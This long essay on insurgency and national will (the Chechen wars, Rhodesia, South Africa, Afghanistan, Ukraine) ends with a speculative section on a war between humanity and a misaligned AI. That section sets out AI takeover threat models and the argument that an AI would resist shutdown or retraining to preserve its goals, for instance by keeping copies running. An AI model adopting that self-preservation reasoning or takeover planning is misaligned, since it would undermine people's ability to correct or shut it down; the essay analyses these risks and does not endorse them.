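President Boris Yeltsin expected a short war. The defence ministry sent about 30,000 troops, many of them in half-strength regiments, according to an essay on Warbird Forum. The army, the interior ministry and the security service each ran its own headquarters. An interior ministry regiment once fought an army regiment for six hours, and friendly fire may have caused 60 per cent of Russian military deaths.

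The Russians took Grozny, the capital, by bombarding it into ruins, and by the summer of 1995 they held most of the towns. In June the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev seized more than a thousand hostages in a hospital at Budyonnovsk, in southern Russia. The Russian prime minister negotiated with him in televised phone calls and agreed to a ceasefire and talks, which gave the rebels time to recover. In August 1996 they retook Grozny from a much larger garrison.

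Russia could have kept fighting. One of its generals threatened to bomb the city and gave civilians 48 hours to leave. Yeltsin's security chief, Alexander Lebed, cancelled the attack and signed an agreement with Maskhadov at Khasavyurt. Russian troops left, and the two sides put off deciding Chechnya's status until the end of 2001.

The official count of Russian military deaths was about 5,500, which soldiers' families thought was far too low. Estimates of civilian deaths are in the tens of thousands. *The Other Side of the COIN* (Meakins, 2017) cites an interior ministry figure of 26,000 people killed in 1994–95 alone, of whom 2,000 were Russian servicemen.

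In 1995, two thirds of Russians opposed using force to keep Chechnya. Television coverage was sharply critical, and Koltsova (2000), in *Change in the Coverage of the Chechen Wars*, thinks televised pictures of battles and suffering helped to stop the war. Yeltsin faced re-election in the summer of 1996 and promised peace during the campaign. This is close to Mack's account of a distant power, even though Chechnya was legally part of Russia, as Algeria had been part of France.

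Yeltsin also argued that letting Chechnya go could start the break-up of Russia. Putin later made the same argument with much more success, so something other than the argument must have changed.

### How Chechnya became a question of Russia's survival

Chechens elected Maskhadov president in January 1997. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes him as moderate and responsible, but he couldn't control the armed groups around him, and kidnapping for ransom or enslavement increased many times over. To outsiders, Chechen independence looked more dangerous than it had in 1996.

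In August 1999, Basayev and an Arab commander known as Khattab led an invasion of Dagestan, the Russian republic next door, to create an Islamic state there. Both men opposed Maskhadov, and they badly overestimated how many Dagestanis would welcome them. Russian troops and local villagers drove them out.

Then in September bombs destroyed apartment buildings in three Russian cities, killing about 300 people. The explosion on Gurianova Street in Moscow killed 100 and wounded 690, according to *Putin’s Path to Victory*, a chapter of *The Kremlin's Noose*. It quotes the human rights activist Sergei Kovalev, who said that after the first shock Russians found themselves in "an entirely different country". Hardly anyone now dared to suggest a peaceful settlement.

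Nobody has settled who planted the bombs. The Russian government blamed militants from the Caucasus, and a Russian court later convicted two men of taking part in a plot that prosecutors traced to Khattab. Chechen leaders denied responsibility. The American Interest's *How Putin Became President* (2016) argues that the evidence points to the Kremlin and the FSB, Russia's security service. People who suspect the FSB often cite an incident in Ryazan that September, when residents found sacks and a detonator in their basement. The FSB said its own officers had put them there as an exercise and that the sacks held sugar.

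If the FSB was responsible, the Russian state manufactured part of the threat that justified the war, whereas if militants were, it made use of a real attack. Most Russians believed Chechens were responsible, so the effect on support for the war was the same either way.

Vladimir Putin, the former head of the FSB, had become prime minister in August with an approval rating of 2 per cent. He described Chechnya as a threat to the whole country. In early 2000 he recalled thinking that unless he stopped the rebels at once, "Russia will cease to exist". He expected them to take Dagestan, then the rest of the Caucasus, then the Muslim republics along the Volga, deep inside Russia. In January 2000 he told troops in Chechnya that their task was "putting an end to the disintegration of Russia", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. Abbas's *Putin and Berezovsky Comment on 1999 Provocation*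 reports that Putin later said Russia had been one step away from mobilisation and a large-scale civil war.

Between the wars, more Russians each year had been willing to accept Chechen independence, but about two thirds now supported using force to keep Russia together. Putin won the presidential election in March 2000. By then his career depended on the war, which gave him a reason to keep fighting whether or not Russia was in danger.

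Even at its height, this support had limits. In December 1999, as the army prepared to storm Grozny, *Russia* (Lambroschini, 1999) reported that about half of Russians opposed an all-out war. People who thought their country was about to disappear would probably have accepted one.

### Support fell, but the war went on

Russians soon began to tire of the second war too. The polling organisation VTsIOM asked them whether to continue the operation or negotiate:

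| Date | Continue | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 36% | 53% |
| Autumn 2001 | 41% | 44% |
| May 2002 | 31% | 62% |

The first two rows come from the Jamestown Foundation's *Polls Show Support for Chechen Operation on Increase* (2001) and the third from its *Russians Say Talk, Not More War* (2002). The attacks of 11 September 2001 may explain the brief recovery. The foundation's *Support For Chechen War Erodes* reports a later series of polls, in which only 24 per cent wanted to continue the war and 26 per cent thought it had been right to send troops in 1999.

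Russia stayed in Chechnya even though nearly two thirds of its people favoured talks, not far below the three quarters who favoured them in France when it left Algeria. Mack argues that opponents of a war have to make it a problem for the government, and in Russia they had less and less power to do so.

Controlling the news was part of this. In a 2000 interview, republished as Frontline's *The Politician*, Putin blamed the first defeat largely on the morale of Russian society. Soldiers had died for their country, he said, while people at home publicly humiliated them. He was determined not to let this happen again. When Andrei Babitsky, a reporter for Radio Liberty, covered the war from the rebel side, Russian forces arrested him and handed him to armed Chechens in exchange for captured soldiers. Putin said that what Babitsky did was "much more dangerous than firing a machine gun".

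Koltsova found that television coverage went from sharp criticism in 1995 to almost unanimous support in 1999. By the end of 2003, most Russians had no source of information about the war except their government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Survey*. Yet 59 per cent of Russians still thought the war was continuing, although the government said life was returning to normal. So the government had hidden the details of the war but had not convinced most Russians that it had won.

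The second war also killed fewer Russian soldiers each month. The first killed about 260 a month on the official count. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) gives at least 5,000 Russian military deaths for the second. Even if all of these came before the end of 2005, that is about 65 a month, a quarter of the earlier rate. The second war's heaviest losses came in its first year, when it was most popular.

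Suppose Russia gave up in 1996 because its losses had exceeded what Chechnya was worth to it. With the same stake and a quarter of the monthly losses, it could have fought for 84 months instead of 21. A war that began in August 1999 could then have lasted until August 2006, by which time Basayev was dead and only a few hundred rebels were still fighting. This estimate is very crude, because it counts only soldiers' deaths, and soldiers' families disputed the official figures for both wars. But it shows that Russia could have lasted much longer without caring any more about Chechnya than before.

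### Firepower and the Kadyrovs

The army had learned from its mistakes. It put all the forces in Chechnya under joint commands led by army generals, and it shelled and bombed towns heavily before sending soldiers in. By the spring of 2000 the rebels had stopped fighting open battles. They split into seventy or eighty groups of ten to twenty-five fighters, who ambushed patrols and laid mines. Meanwhile, nearly 80,000 Russian troops occupied an area the size of New Jersey.

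The Russians' main method against these groups was the *zachistka*, or sweep. Soldiers surrounded a village, checked everyone's papers and took away people they suspected. Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002) describes torture, extortion and looting during sweeps, after which hundreds of people fled to neighbouring Ingushetia. About 5,000 people disappeared during the war, by Lyall's figures, and between 15,000 and 25,000 civilians died.

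Russia also found Chechens to fight on its side. Akhmad Kadyrov, Chechnya's chief mufti, had supported the rebels in the first war but broke with them in 1999, partly because he opposed the foreign Islamists. Putin put him in charge of Chechnya in 2000. Kadyrov recruited many former rebels into his force, the *kadyrovtsy*, who executed some of the recruits they suspected of rejoining the rebels. A bomb killed Kadyrov in May 2004, and his son Ramzan took over the force and later the republic.

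Putin had described the idea in the 2000 interview as creating "a local elite" that would see an advantage in staying in Russia. Moscow gave the Kadyrovs money and let them run Chechnya almost as they liked. A Chechen fighter who surrendered would now live under a brutal Chechen ruler, and perhaps get a job and a gun from him. These terms fell far short of independence, but they were much milder than what Stalin had done. Like Colonel Karuna's defection in Sri Lanka, the arrangement moved fighters and local knowledge from the insurgents to the government.

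### Did brutality work?

Many researchers think that indiscriminate violence helps insurgents, because survivors join them for revenge or protection. Lyall tested this with 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen settlements between June 2000 and December 2005. The effect of shelling is hard to judge when an army shells the places that already have the most rebels, but much of this fire was close to random. Soldiers at one base, Shali, fired at random times and places to make it dangerous for rebels to move about. Lyall attributes most of the strikes from the other base, Khankala, to accidents and drunken soldiers.

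The Russians shelled 73 of the 147 settlements within range at least once. For each strike, Lyall paired the settlement that was hit with one that escaped shelling but was similar in population, poverty, altitude, recent rebel attacks and other characteristics. He then counted rebel attacks in the ninety days before and after the strike.

| | Average attacks before | Average attacks after |
|---|---|---|
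| Shelled settlements | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar settlements not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell in both groups, but by about half an attack more where shells had landed, a 24 per cent reduction. Over all the strikes, that comes to about 81 fewer attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Lyall estimates this saved the lives of about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian Chechens. The shelling killed at least 265 people. He calls such violence morally abhorrent and says his findings don't endorse it.

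The rebels could simply have moved to the next village. Lyall checked the neighbouring settlements and found no sign of it.

In *Random or Retributive?*, Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) object that ninety days is too short. Using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages, they found that random violence increased rebel attacks in the same area, but only after at least six months. When the Russians deliberately punished a village, its avengers waited at least nine months and attacked somewhere else, to protect their families from another reprisal.

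Lyall anticipated part of this objection. He measured how soon the first attack came after each strike and found that it was most likely within two weeks and steadily less likely after that. But these villages already had about two attacks every ninety days, so the first one after a strike could easily have been unrelated to the shelling. Revenge could also still have followed the next year. Souleimanov and Siroky's argument seems stronger to me. Lyall's result is good evidence that shelling disrupted rebels for a few months, and he warns against using it to explain who won the war.

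Zhukov's *Repression Works (just not in moderation)* (2022) covers more than 35,000 acts of government violence and 9,000 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He finds that repression provokes rebels until it becomes so intense that they can't replace their losses. In one version of his model, the expected number of rebel attacks in a district is less than one after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and less than one again after a month with 250.

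This is the formal models' replacement arithmetic, and it may be right. However, the average district saw only 17 operations a month, so the downward half of the curve depends on very few cases. A second version of the model predicts 297 attacks in a month just before the rebels collapse, though no district in the data had more than 64. The data support the claim that moderate repression backfires much better than the claim that extreme repression works.

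### Chechens against Chechens

Lyall's other study, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), compares sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units with similar sweeps by Russian soldiers alone between 2000 and 2005. Rebel attacks fell by about 40 per cent after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. Lyall thinks the Chechen soldiers knew the local families, so they could tell who the rebels were and make believable threats against people who wouldn't cooperate. Some of the Chechen soldiers had been rebels themselves.

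He calls the evidence for an ethnic advantage tentative. Many of these Chechens had also been rebels, so the effects of ethnicity and rebel experience are hard to separate. Nor were Chechen units necessarily gentler. openDemocracy's *Chechnya The Torchings* describes how Chechen police burned the homes of at least two dozen families in 2008 and 2009 because their relatives were allegedly insurgents. Such threats work best when the police know which families have relatives in the insurgency.

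Both studies compare villages within the same war, and the Russian government was equally determined in all of them, so neither study is evidence about Moscow's will. They also can't explain why Russia lost in 1996. Russia shelled villages indiscriminately in the first war too, so brutality of the kind Arreguín-Toft describes can't by itself explain the different result.

### Stakes, costs or means?

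Russians clearly believed they had more at stake in 1999 than in the first war. This explains why they accepted a second invasion three years after rejecting the first, and it probably helped the government through the difficult first winter. It doesn't explain why Russia kept fighting after 2001, when most Russians wanted to negotiate.

We can compare Putin's own resolve with that of Yeltsin's government because the rebels took hostages under both. In 1995, Basayev took hostages at Budyonnovsk and won a ceasefire. In October 2002, Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw. Putin refused, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas Russian forces used in the rescue. In September 2004, Basayev's men took a school in Beslan, and more than 330 people died. Putin again made no concession. He would have behaved the same way whether he believed what he said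 about Russia breaking up or thought that looking weak would end his political career.

Putin could sustain this resolve because the war put little burden on the public. Yeltsin had faced a real election and hostile television while soldiers were dying four times as fast. I think this difference explains more of Russia's persistence after 2001 than any change in what ordinary Russians thought was at stake.

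But persistence alone would have given Russia an endless guerrilla war. By Lyall's figures, 10,000 to 12,000 fighters initially resisted the invasion, and only 500 to 750 were still active by 2005. Many of the rest had changed sides. The rebels lost the means to fight partly because fighters lost the will to continue, as they decided that independence was no longer worth the risk and the Kadyrovs offered them a way out.

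This also limits what we can conclude about Moscow's will. After 2000 the rebels were never strong enough to do anything like retaking Grozny. If they had trapped thousands of Russian soldiers there in 2002, when 62 per cent of the public already favoured talks, Putin might have had to negotiate too.

The violence continued after Russia declared the operation over. In the next 300 days, fighting in Chechnya killed 291 people, twice as many as in the 300 days before, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Upsurge in Violence in Chechnya Since the Counter-Terrorism Operation's Official End*. The violence later subsided, and Meakins gives 341 deaths across the whole North Caucasus in 2014 and about 200 in 2015.

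### Was Russia's survival really at stake?

The best evidence that Chechen independence didn't threaten to break up Russia is that no other region followed Chechnya while it was independent in practice, from 1996 to 1999. Tatarstan, the only other republic that refused to sign the federation treaty of 1992, had negotiated a deal with Moscow and stayed. Dagestan was poor, mostly Muslim and right next to Chechnya, so it should have been the first to follow, but its villagers took up arms against the fighters who invaded from Chechnya.

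Losing the Caucasus would have left a Russian state with well over 90 per cent of its people and nearly all of its territory. But Putin could reasonably have worried about a wider war in the region. The Soviet Union had broken up only eight years earlier, which almost nobody had predicted, and the invasion of Dagestan showed that some Chechen commanders wanted more than Chechnya.

Putin's career, and perhaps Russia's control of the Caucasus, depended on winning the second war, but the survival of the Russian state and people did not. Russia's leaders presented it as a war for national survival, and a real invasion and bombings that nobody has fully explained helped them persuade most Russians for about two years. By the time the public changed its mind, the government had reduced the war's burden and visibility enough to continue it without public support.

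## When have sides fighting for survival lost, and distant powers won?

Mack expected settler regimes to be harder to beat than colonial powers because they no longer had a mother country that could withdraw them. Within twenty years of his article, two of the three he named, white Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa, had given up power through negotiations. Three other governments that faced destruction, in South Vietnam, Afghanistan and Syria, collapsed within months while most of their soldiers were still alive. All five cases are evidence, of varying strength, against the claim that protracted war fails against defenders whose survival is at stake.

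### Rhodesia

Whites were about 4 per cent of Rhodesia's people when Ian Smith's government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. The guerrilla war became serious at the end of 1972, and for a few years the Rhodesian army coped well. Then Portugal left Mozambique in 1975, which opened more than 1,000 kilometres of border to the guerrillas. Rhodesia had also been evading United Nations sanctions by trading through Mozambique and South Africa, so when Mozambique's new government closed the border in March 1976, Rhodesia was left dependent on South Africa for oil and ammunition.

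South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, decided he would rather have a moderate black government next door than an endless war, so he withdrew the police he had lent to Smith and held up supplies. In September 1976 Smith publicly accepted majority rule within two years. Mack had suggested that the more a power depends on outside support, the more outside pressure affects the result. He was writing about distant powers, but the point applies even better to Rhodesia, which had only one supplier left.

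Smith spent the next three years trying to arrange a black government that would leave whites with most of their influence. The guerrillas rejected this plan, and the war got worse. By the late 1970s white men under 38 could spend about half the year in uniform, and in 1979 the government began calling up men in their fifties. Businesses couldn't run with their staff away, and families left. In 1978 roughly 14,000 more whites emigrated than arrived, about one in twenty of the white population. The government let emigrants take very little money with them, which probably kept some people from leaving.

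The settlement, reached at Lancaster House in London in December 1979, reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites for seven years, protected their pensions, and for ten years largely prevented the new government from taking farmland without the owner's consent. Whites would lose control of the state but keep their houses and farms, and anyone who disliked the result could still leave. As in the formal model, tolerable terms reduced what they had at stake. Robert Mugabe won the election, and Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980.

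The guarantees didn't last, and Mugabe's government began seizing white farms in 2000. But by then, a farmer who had accepted the deal in 1979 had kept the farm for twenty years, which left plenty of time to sell it.

### South Africa

White South Africans were in a stronger position. They numbered about five million, roughly 13 per cent of the population, and had a modern army and six nuclear bombs. The guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC) never came close to threatening the state militarily. The government suffered instead from a long revolt in the black townships, strikes, and the loss of foreign money. In 1985 American banks refused to renew their loans to South Africa, and the next year Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. White men had to serve two years in the military, and a growing number refused or went abroad.

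Still, the government could have kept going for years. President F.W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, partly because the end of the Cold War made the organisation less frightening, and partly because he expected to get better terms then than later. In March 1992 nearly 69 per cent of white voters backed the negotiations. The ANC agreed to share power for five years, honour civil servants' jobs and pensions, protect property and allow an amnesty for political crimes. By the time it won the election of April 1994, de Klerk's government had dismantled its nuclear bombs. De Klerk became a deputy president in the new government.

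Emigration matters less in South Africa than in Rhodesia. Many English-speaking whites could have moved to Britain or Australia, but most Afrikaners had no other country. They gave up power anyway, so having nowhere to go isn't enough to make people fight to the end. If the ANC had promised to expel them, the vote would surely have gone the other way.

Rhodesia and South Africa are good evidence that a regime may negotiate its own end, but much weaker evidence of what people do when they expect to be killed, because settlers who lose their dominance can go on living where they are. South Africa is also only partly a case of protracted war, since the banks probably did more damage to the regime than the guerrillas did.

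### Three armies that dissolved

The other three governments got no comparable deal, and their supporters had good reason to fear defeat.

| Government | Forces on paper | Final campaign | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | about 1 million, including militias | 10 March – 30 April 1975 | 51 days |
| Afghan Republic | about 300,000 | 1 May – 15 August 2021 | 106 days |
| Assad's Syria | perhaps 130,000–170,000 | 27 November – 8 December 2024 | 11 days |

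These armies stopped working as armies while they still had people, unlike the Tamil Tigers, who ran out. The situation of a soldier in one outpost among hundreds shows how that can happen to a side with everything to lose.

Suppose a soldier thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of dying if he fights and the rest of the army holds, a 60 per cent chance if he fights and the rest collapses, and a 20 per cent chance if he surrenders now. Fighting is then safer only if he is at least 73 per cent sure that the others will hold. However much he cares about the republic's survival, it hardly affects his choice, because one man in 300,000 can't save it.

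Now suppose most soldiers are 80 per cent sure. Two nearby outposts surrender, and soldiers in the district become only 70 per cent sure. A third outpost then surrenders, which gives a fourth even less reason to stay. The whole army can collapse this way even though nearly everyone in it wanted to win. Mack describes a "bandwagon effect" that strengthens a nation under threat, as people who might have given in see everyone else resisting, but the same effect can also work in reverse.

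The enemy's treatment of prisoners strongly affects whether a soldier should fight on. If the enemy shoots half of them, he should fight even if he is only 18 per cent sure that the others will, but if surrender carries only a 10 per cent risk of death, he needs to be 91 per cent sure. An attacker who wants an army to dissolve should therefore let soldiers go home and make sure that everyone hears about it.

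### Afghanistan

The Taliban did almost exactly this in May 2021. According to *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, published by the US military academy's Combating Terrorism Center, they surrounded seven outposts in Laghman province and sent in village elders with the message to surrender or die. One elder told the soldiers that "reinforcements aren't coming". All seven outposts surrendered, and at least 120 soldiers and police went free in return for their weapons. By the end of the month, the Taliban had negotiated the surrender of 26 outposts and bases and four district centres across four provinces.

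The elder was mostly right about reinforcements. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, attributes the collapse in morale to the American decision to leave, agreed with the Taliban in February 2020. Afghan units had relied on American airstrikes, 7,423 of them in 2019 alone, to avoid heavy losses. Soldiers had also counted on the Americans to make the Afghan government pay them. Once American contractors left, the Afghan air force couldn't maintain its aircraft, and *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* reports that 60 per cent of the Black Hawk helicopters were soon out of use. Many bases had depended on those aircraft for ammunition and food.

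Many Afghans were willing to fight, despite President Biden's remark that the United States had given them everything except "the will to fight for that future". In early June 2021, unofficial reports put Afghan casualties, including civilians, at up to 100 a day, and a member of parliament from Ghor province complained that nobody was collecting the dead. The army's collapse also took much longer than the eleven days described by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Long War Journal counted 217 of 407 districts under government control in November 2017, 129 in April 2021 and 94 by the middle of June.

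The Afghan forces' will to fight is hard to separate from their means. A soldier who has no ammunition and expects no help may be brave and still see no point in dying. But the same shortages might have done less damage if soldiers elsewhere had been sure that the cities would hold. *Lessons from the Collapse* was written by an analyst who had criticised the Afghan forces for years but still expected them to defend the cities. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell on the 15th.

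The people with the most to fear often had the best means of escape, and most of the republic's leaders could flee. President Ashraf Ghani flew out on the day Kabul fell. Some pilots flew their aircraft to neighbouring countries with their families and comrades on board. Some of the special forces, who had fought hardest, fled to Iran, according to Task & Purpose.

Afghanistan is the strongest case here against the proposition. The Taliban fought for twenty years, exhausted a distant power, and then beat a home government that had nowhere to retreat to. The government fell only after its patron left, but in practice, a home government that can't fight without a distant power's help can hold out only as long as that power does.

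### South Vietnam and Syria

South Vietnam also lost its patron before its defeat. American military aid fell from about $2.3 billion in 1973 to $700 million for 1975, and the South Vietnamese army had learned to fight with American quantities of fuel and shells. In March 1975 North Vietnam took the town of Ban Me Thuot, and President Thieu suddenly ordered his forces out of the Central Highlands. About 60,000 soldiers set out and only about 20,000 reached the coast.

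Soldiers' families usually lived near their posts, so as the North Vietnamese approached, thousands of men deserted to get their wives and children out. One division held the town of Xuan Loc for nearly two weeks in April, which suggests that the army could fight when its commanders stayed and its units held together. Thieu left for Taiwan on 25 April, and Saigon fell five days later. Protracted war had led the Americans to withdraw, but North Vietnam defeated the South with a conventional invasion, using tanks and regular divisions.

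Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria survived a long war before it fell. From 2011 many Alawites, Assad's own minority, believed they would be massacred if he lost power, and very many died fighting for him. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah helped him recover most of the country. By 2024 ordinary soldiers were earning less than $40 a month, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

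On 27 November, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive towards Aleppo and took the city within three days. They promised to protect minorities and offered safety to soldiers who surrendered. Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise on 4 December, but his soldiers kept deserting. He fled to Moscow on 8 December, and many of his officials learned of it from the news.

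Alawites were still in danger in 2024. In March 2025, after an uprising by Assad loyalists, fighters aligned with the new government and others killed about 1,400 people on the coast, most of them Alawite civilians. But by 2024, fewer Alawites believed that Assad could protect them or that their neighbours would keep trying to.

### When distant powers held on

Britain won two long wars far from home that, by Mack's argument, it should have tired of. In South Africa it sent about 450,000 soldiers between 1899 and 1902, of whom some 22,000 died, mostly from disease. The war had bitter critics in Britain, but the soldiers were volunteers, the government won an election in 1900 after capturing the Boer capitals, and the guerrilla phase lasted less than two years after that. In Malaya, communist guerrillas killed only about 500 British soldiers between 1948 and 1960, while the colony's rubber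 and tin earned Britain dollars it badly needed. Most Malays opposed the insurgents, who were largely Chinese. Britain also promised independence and granted it in 1957, so it could win the war and leave. Britain stayed willing to fight both wars largely because the burden remained bearable until the enemy weakened.

The Boers had far more at stake than Britain, since defeat would end their two republics. In May 1902 their delegates met at Vereeniging to decide whether to keep fighting. Their women and children were dying in British camps, and thousands of Boers had gone over to the British. Some delegates argued for giving up the republics because more war would destroy the Boer people. The delegates voted 54 to 6 to accept British rule. Britain offered an amnesty, money for rebuilding and eventual self-government, and left black South Africans without the vote. In 1910 a former Boer general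 became prime minister of a united South Africa.

### Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine tests these ideas, but its outcome is still unknown. Both governments call the war existential. That is true at least for the Ukrainian state, since Russia tried to capture Kyiv and replace the government in February 2022. Putin has said that the West wants to break up Russia and that he doesn't know whether the Russian people could survive this in their present form, according to Dawn's *Putin calls Ukraine war a battle for Russia's survival* (2023). ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 27, 2023* (2023), from an American research institute, calls that framing false. The institute seems right, because Russia could stop the war and still have its territory, its government and the world's largest nuclear arsenal, though Putin himself might be in more danger.

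The front in Ukraine has barely moved for months. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compares maps from May and November and reports that Ukraine gained more ground than it lost in at least three months of the year. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, the military newsletter Jomini of the West (2026) reports that Russia lost slightly more ground than it gained in each of the six weeks to the end of November, and judges that its autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength. CIA director John Ratcliffe called the situation "virtually a strategic stalemate", according to *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026). Ratcliffe thinks Putin may consider negotiating seriously if Ukraine holds out this winter.

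Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) uses leaked government statistics to estimate 490,000 registered Russian military deaths in Ukraine by the end of September, and more than 700,000 when it includes the missing. The registered deaths average about 8,900 a month, more than thirty times the official rate in the first Chechen war, which Russia gave up after 21 months.

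Russia's staying power so far seems to come from keeping the burden away from people who might protest, as in the second Chechen war but on a far larger scale. After an unpopular call-up of 300,000 men in 2022, the Kremlin has mostly relied on volunteers, who in poorer regions can get a signing bonus worth several years' wages. Another possible explanation is that Russians believe Putin when he says their survival is at stake, but the Kremlin has avoided testing this. A government confident of that belief could ask much more of its people for much less money.

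Ukraine's survival is more clearly at stake than Russia's, yet Ukraine still struggles to find soldiers. A man may want the country to survive and still hope that others will do the fighting. ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) reports that some units are at half strength. In March the defence minister said that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. The army has about a million people, and the country has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59.

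Yet Ukraine hasn't collapsed as Afghanistan did. President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv in February 2022 and filmed himself in the street with his ministers, so soldiers deciding whether to fight could see that their leaders hadn't left. Foreign weapons and money kept coming. Surrender also looks dangerous, because Ukrainians found that civilians had been killed in Bucha after Russian troops withdrew from the town. Each of these facts gives Ukrainians a reason to expect one another to keep fighting.

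Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the present front line, which would leave about a fifth of Ukraine in Russian hands. People fighting for survival will evidently give up a lot if they expect to survive the deal. Russia wants Ukraine to hand over the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that it has failed to capture, including fortified cities that Ukraine would need if Russia attacked again. The Kremlin rejects a truce because it would let Ukraine recover, according to The Moscow Times' *Кремль заявил, что будет продолжать войну ради «мира на столетия»* (2026).

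The war in Ukraine has so far shown that fighting for survival can hold a weaker country together for nearly five years with a great deal of help, but not that it would be enough without the help. At the end of November, the European Union still hadn't approved the loan on which Ukraine's 2027 budget depends.

### When a survival stake produces endurance

These cases suggest that a threat to a side's survival helps it outlast a distant power only under four conditions. The first is that the side's members share the threat. A threat to a president and his relatives won't keep a conscript on $40 a month at his post. Mack notes that occupation usually hurts some groups much more than others, so unity against it can always break.

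They also have to be unable to escape it individually. Whether they can emigrate, desert or change sides depends on the enemy as much as on geography. Even if a government closes its borders and punishes deserters, people can still escape by defecting to an enemy that treats defectors well, but not to one that massacres prisoners.

One condition is that nobody has offered the side fighting for survival terms it could live with and believe in. White South Africans had such terms by 1993. The Sri Lankan government had something close to them in 2002 but no longer trusted them by 2006.

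Finally, their means have to last. The Tamil Tigers met the first three conditions about as well as any group could, at least among their core fighters, and the Sri Lankan army still destroyed them. When a government depends on a patron, voters in another country partly decide whether its means last. Losing the patron can also undo the other conditions, because soldiers who expect the ammunition to run out will start looking for a way out while they still can.

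Ukraine will be a good test of this list. It clearly meets the third condition for now and partly meets the first two, while the fourth depends heavily on its allies. If they keep sending money and weapons and Ukraine collapses anyway, the list is incomplete.

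## Whose stakes would be limited in a conflict between humanity and an AI?

Mack's explanation of why distant powers give up depends on four features of their wars. The weaker side can't threaten the stronger side's survival, and the stronger side can go home. The stronger side divides politically as its losses grow, while the weaker side faces occupation or destruction and so keeps fighting. If a misaligned AI tried to take control of the world while people still ran the armies, power stations and chip factories, humanity would be the stronger side. But at least the first two features would be missing, because the AI could threaten humanity's survival and humanity would have no home to withdraw to.

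### Could the AI destroy humanity, and could humanity leave?

The Vietnamese could capture a French camp but couldn't invade France, whereas an AI could strike in any country with an internet connection. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects even AI systems with roughly human abilities to be capable of cyberattacks, drone attacks and biological terrorism. An engineered disease could reach every continent within weeks, so an AI might threaten the survival of its stronger opponent, which none of Mack's insurgents could do.

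Humanity's stake also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that only wanted to keep running on a few rented servers would demand less than the Vietnamese did. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a superintelligence, an AI that thinks better than all of humanity together, would be satisfied with so little. They argue that at least one of its many preferences would probably be open-ended, so the AI could always use a little more energy. In their scenario, its factories would multiply until the Earth couldn't lose heat any faster, by which time the oceans would have boiled. People would die even if the AI had no wish to harm them.

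Some people hope that such an AI would leave the Earth alone, since the planet has only 0.2 per cent of the solar system's mass outside the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone with fifty billion dollars won't give you a hundred million just because it is only 0.2 per cent of their fortune. But billionaires often give away much more than that to causes they care about, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if the AI doesn't care about people at all, as they predict in their book.

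Humanity also has nowhere to withdraw to. The nearest equivalent would be to give up the computers the AI runs on, and people may not be able to do even that. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that powerful systems run across many of them and have no single off switch. Turning off every copy would also win the war, so it would differ from France's withdrawal, which left Indochina to its enemy.

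So humanity would be in much the same position as the Sri Lankan government. Goldstein similarly imagines AIs and people as two ethnic groups in one country, with the AIs fighting a guerrilla war against human governments.

### Would politics divide the human side?

Mack's condition about political division would probably hold, though for a different reason. In the wars he studied, people quarrelled because a limited war competed with other things they wanted. People facing an AI might disagree about whether it was dangerous, or whether it would reward those who helped it.

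Mack also cites the sociologist Lewis Coser's argument that an outside threat unites people only if they already think of themselves as a group worth keeping. Coser gives the example of France in the Second World War, when the government couldn't overcome the country's existing divisions. Humanity has about two hundred governments rather than one, and some are bitter rivals. The companies that know the most about AI also make money from it.

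Some people would probably help the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chatbot that used its X account to ask for money to rent its own server, and the billionaire Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had grown attached to it protested until the company brought it back. People wanted to keep both systems running, though neither was trying to take over the world.

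One big difference from Mack's cases is that no single government could end a war with an AI by giving up. French opponents of the Algerian war could end it by persuading their government to withdraw. A government that wanted peace with an AI could surrender only its own country, and every other country would still face the same enemy, perhaps with fewer allies.

### What would the AI lose?

The usual argument that an AI would fight for survival is that, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "a dead AI would have trouble fulfilling its other preferences". This doesn't assume that the AI fears death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

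On this argument, the AI's real stake is the future of its goals. If people deleted 9,900 of its 10,000 copies but the remaining hundred could copy themselves, its goals would only be delayed. If people instead left every copy running but retrained them all to want something else, that would be a complete defeat by the AI's original goals. People could therefore reduce its stake a little by promising to store it rather than delete it, but the promise would mean much less if they also planned to change what it wanted.

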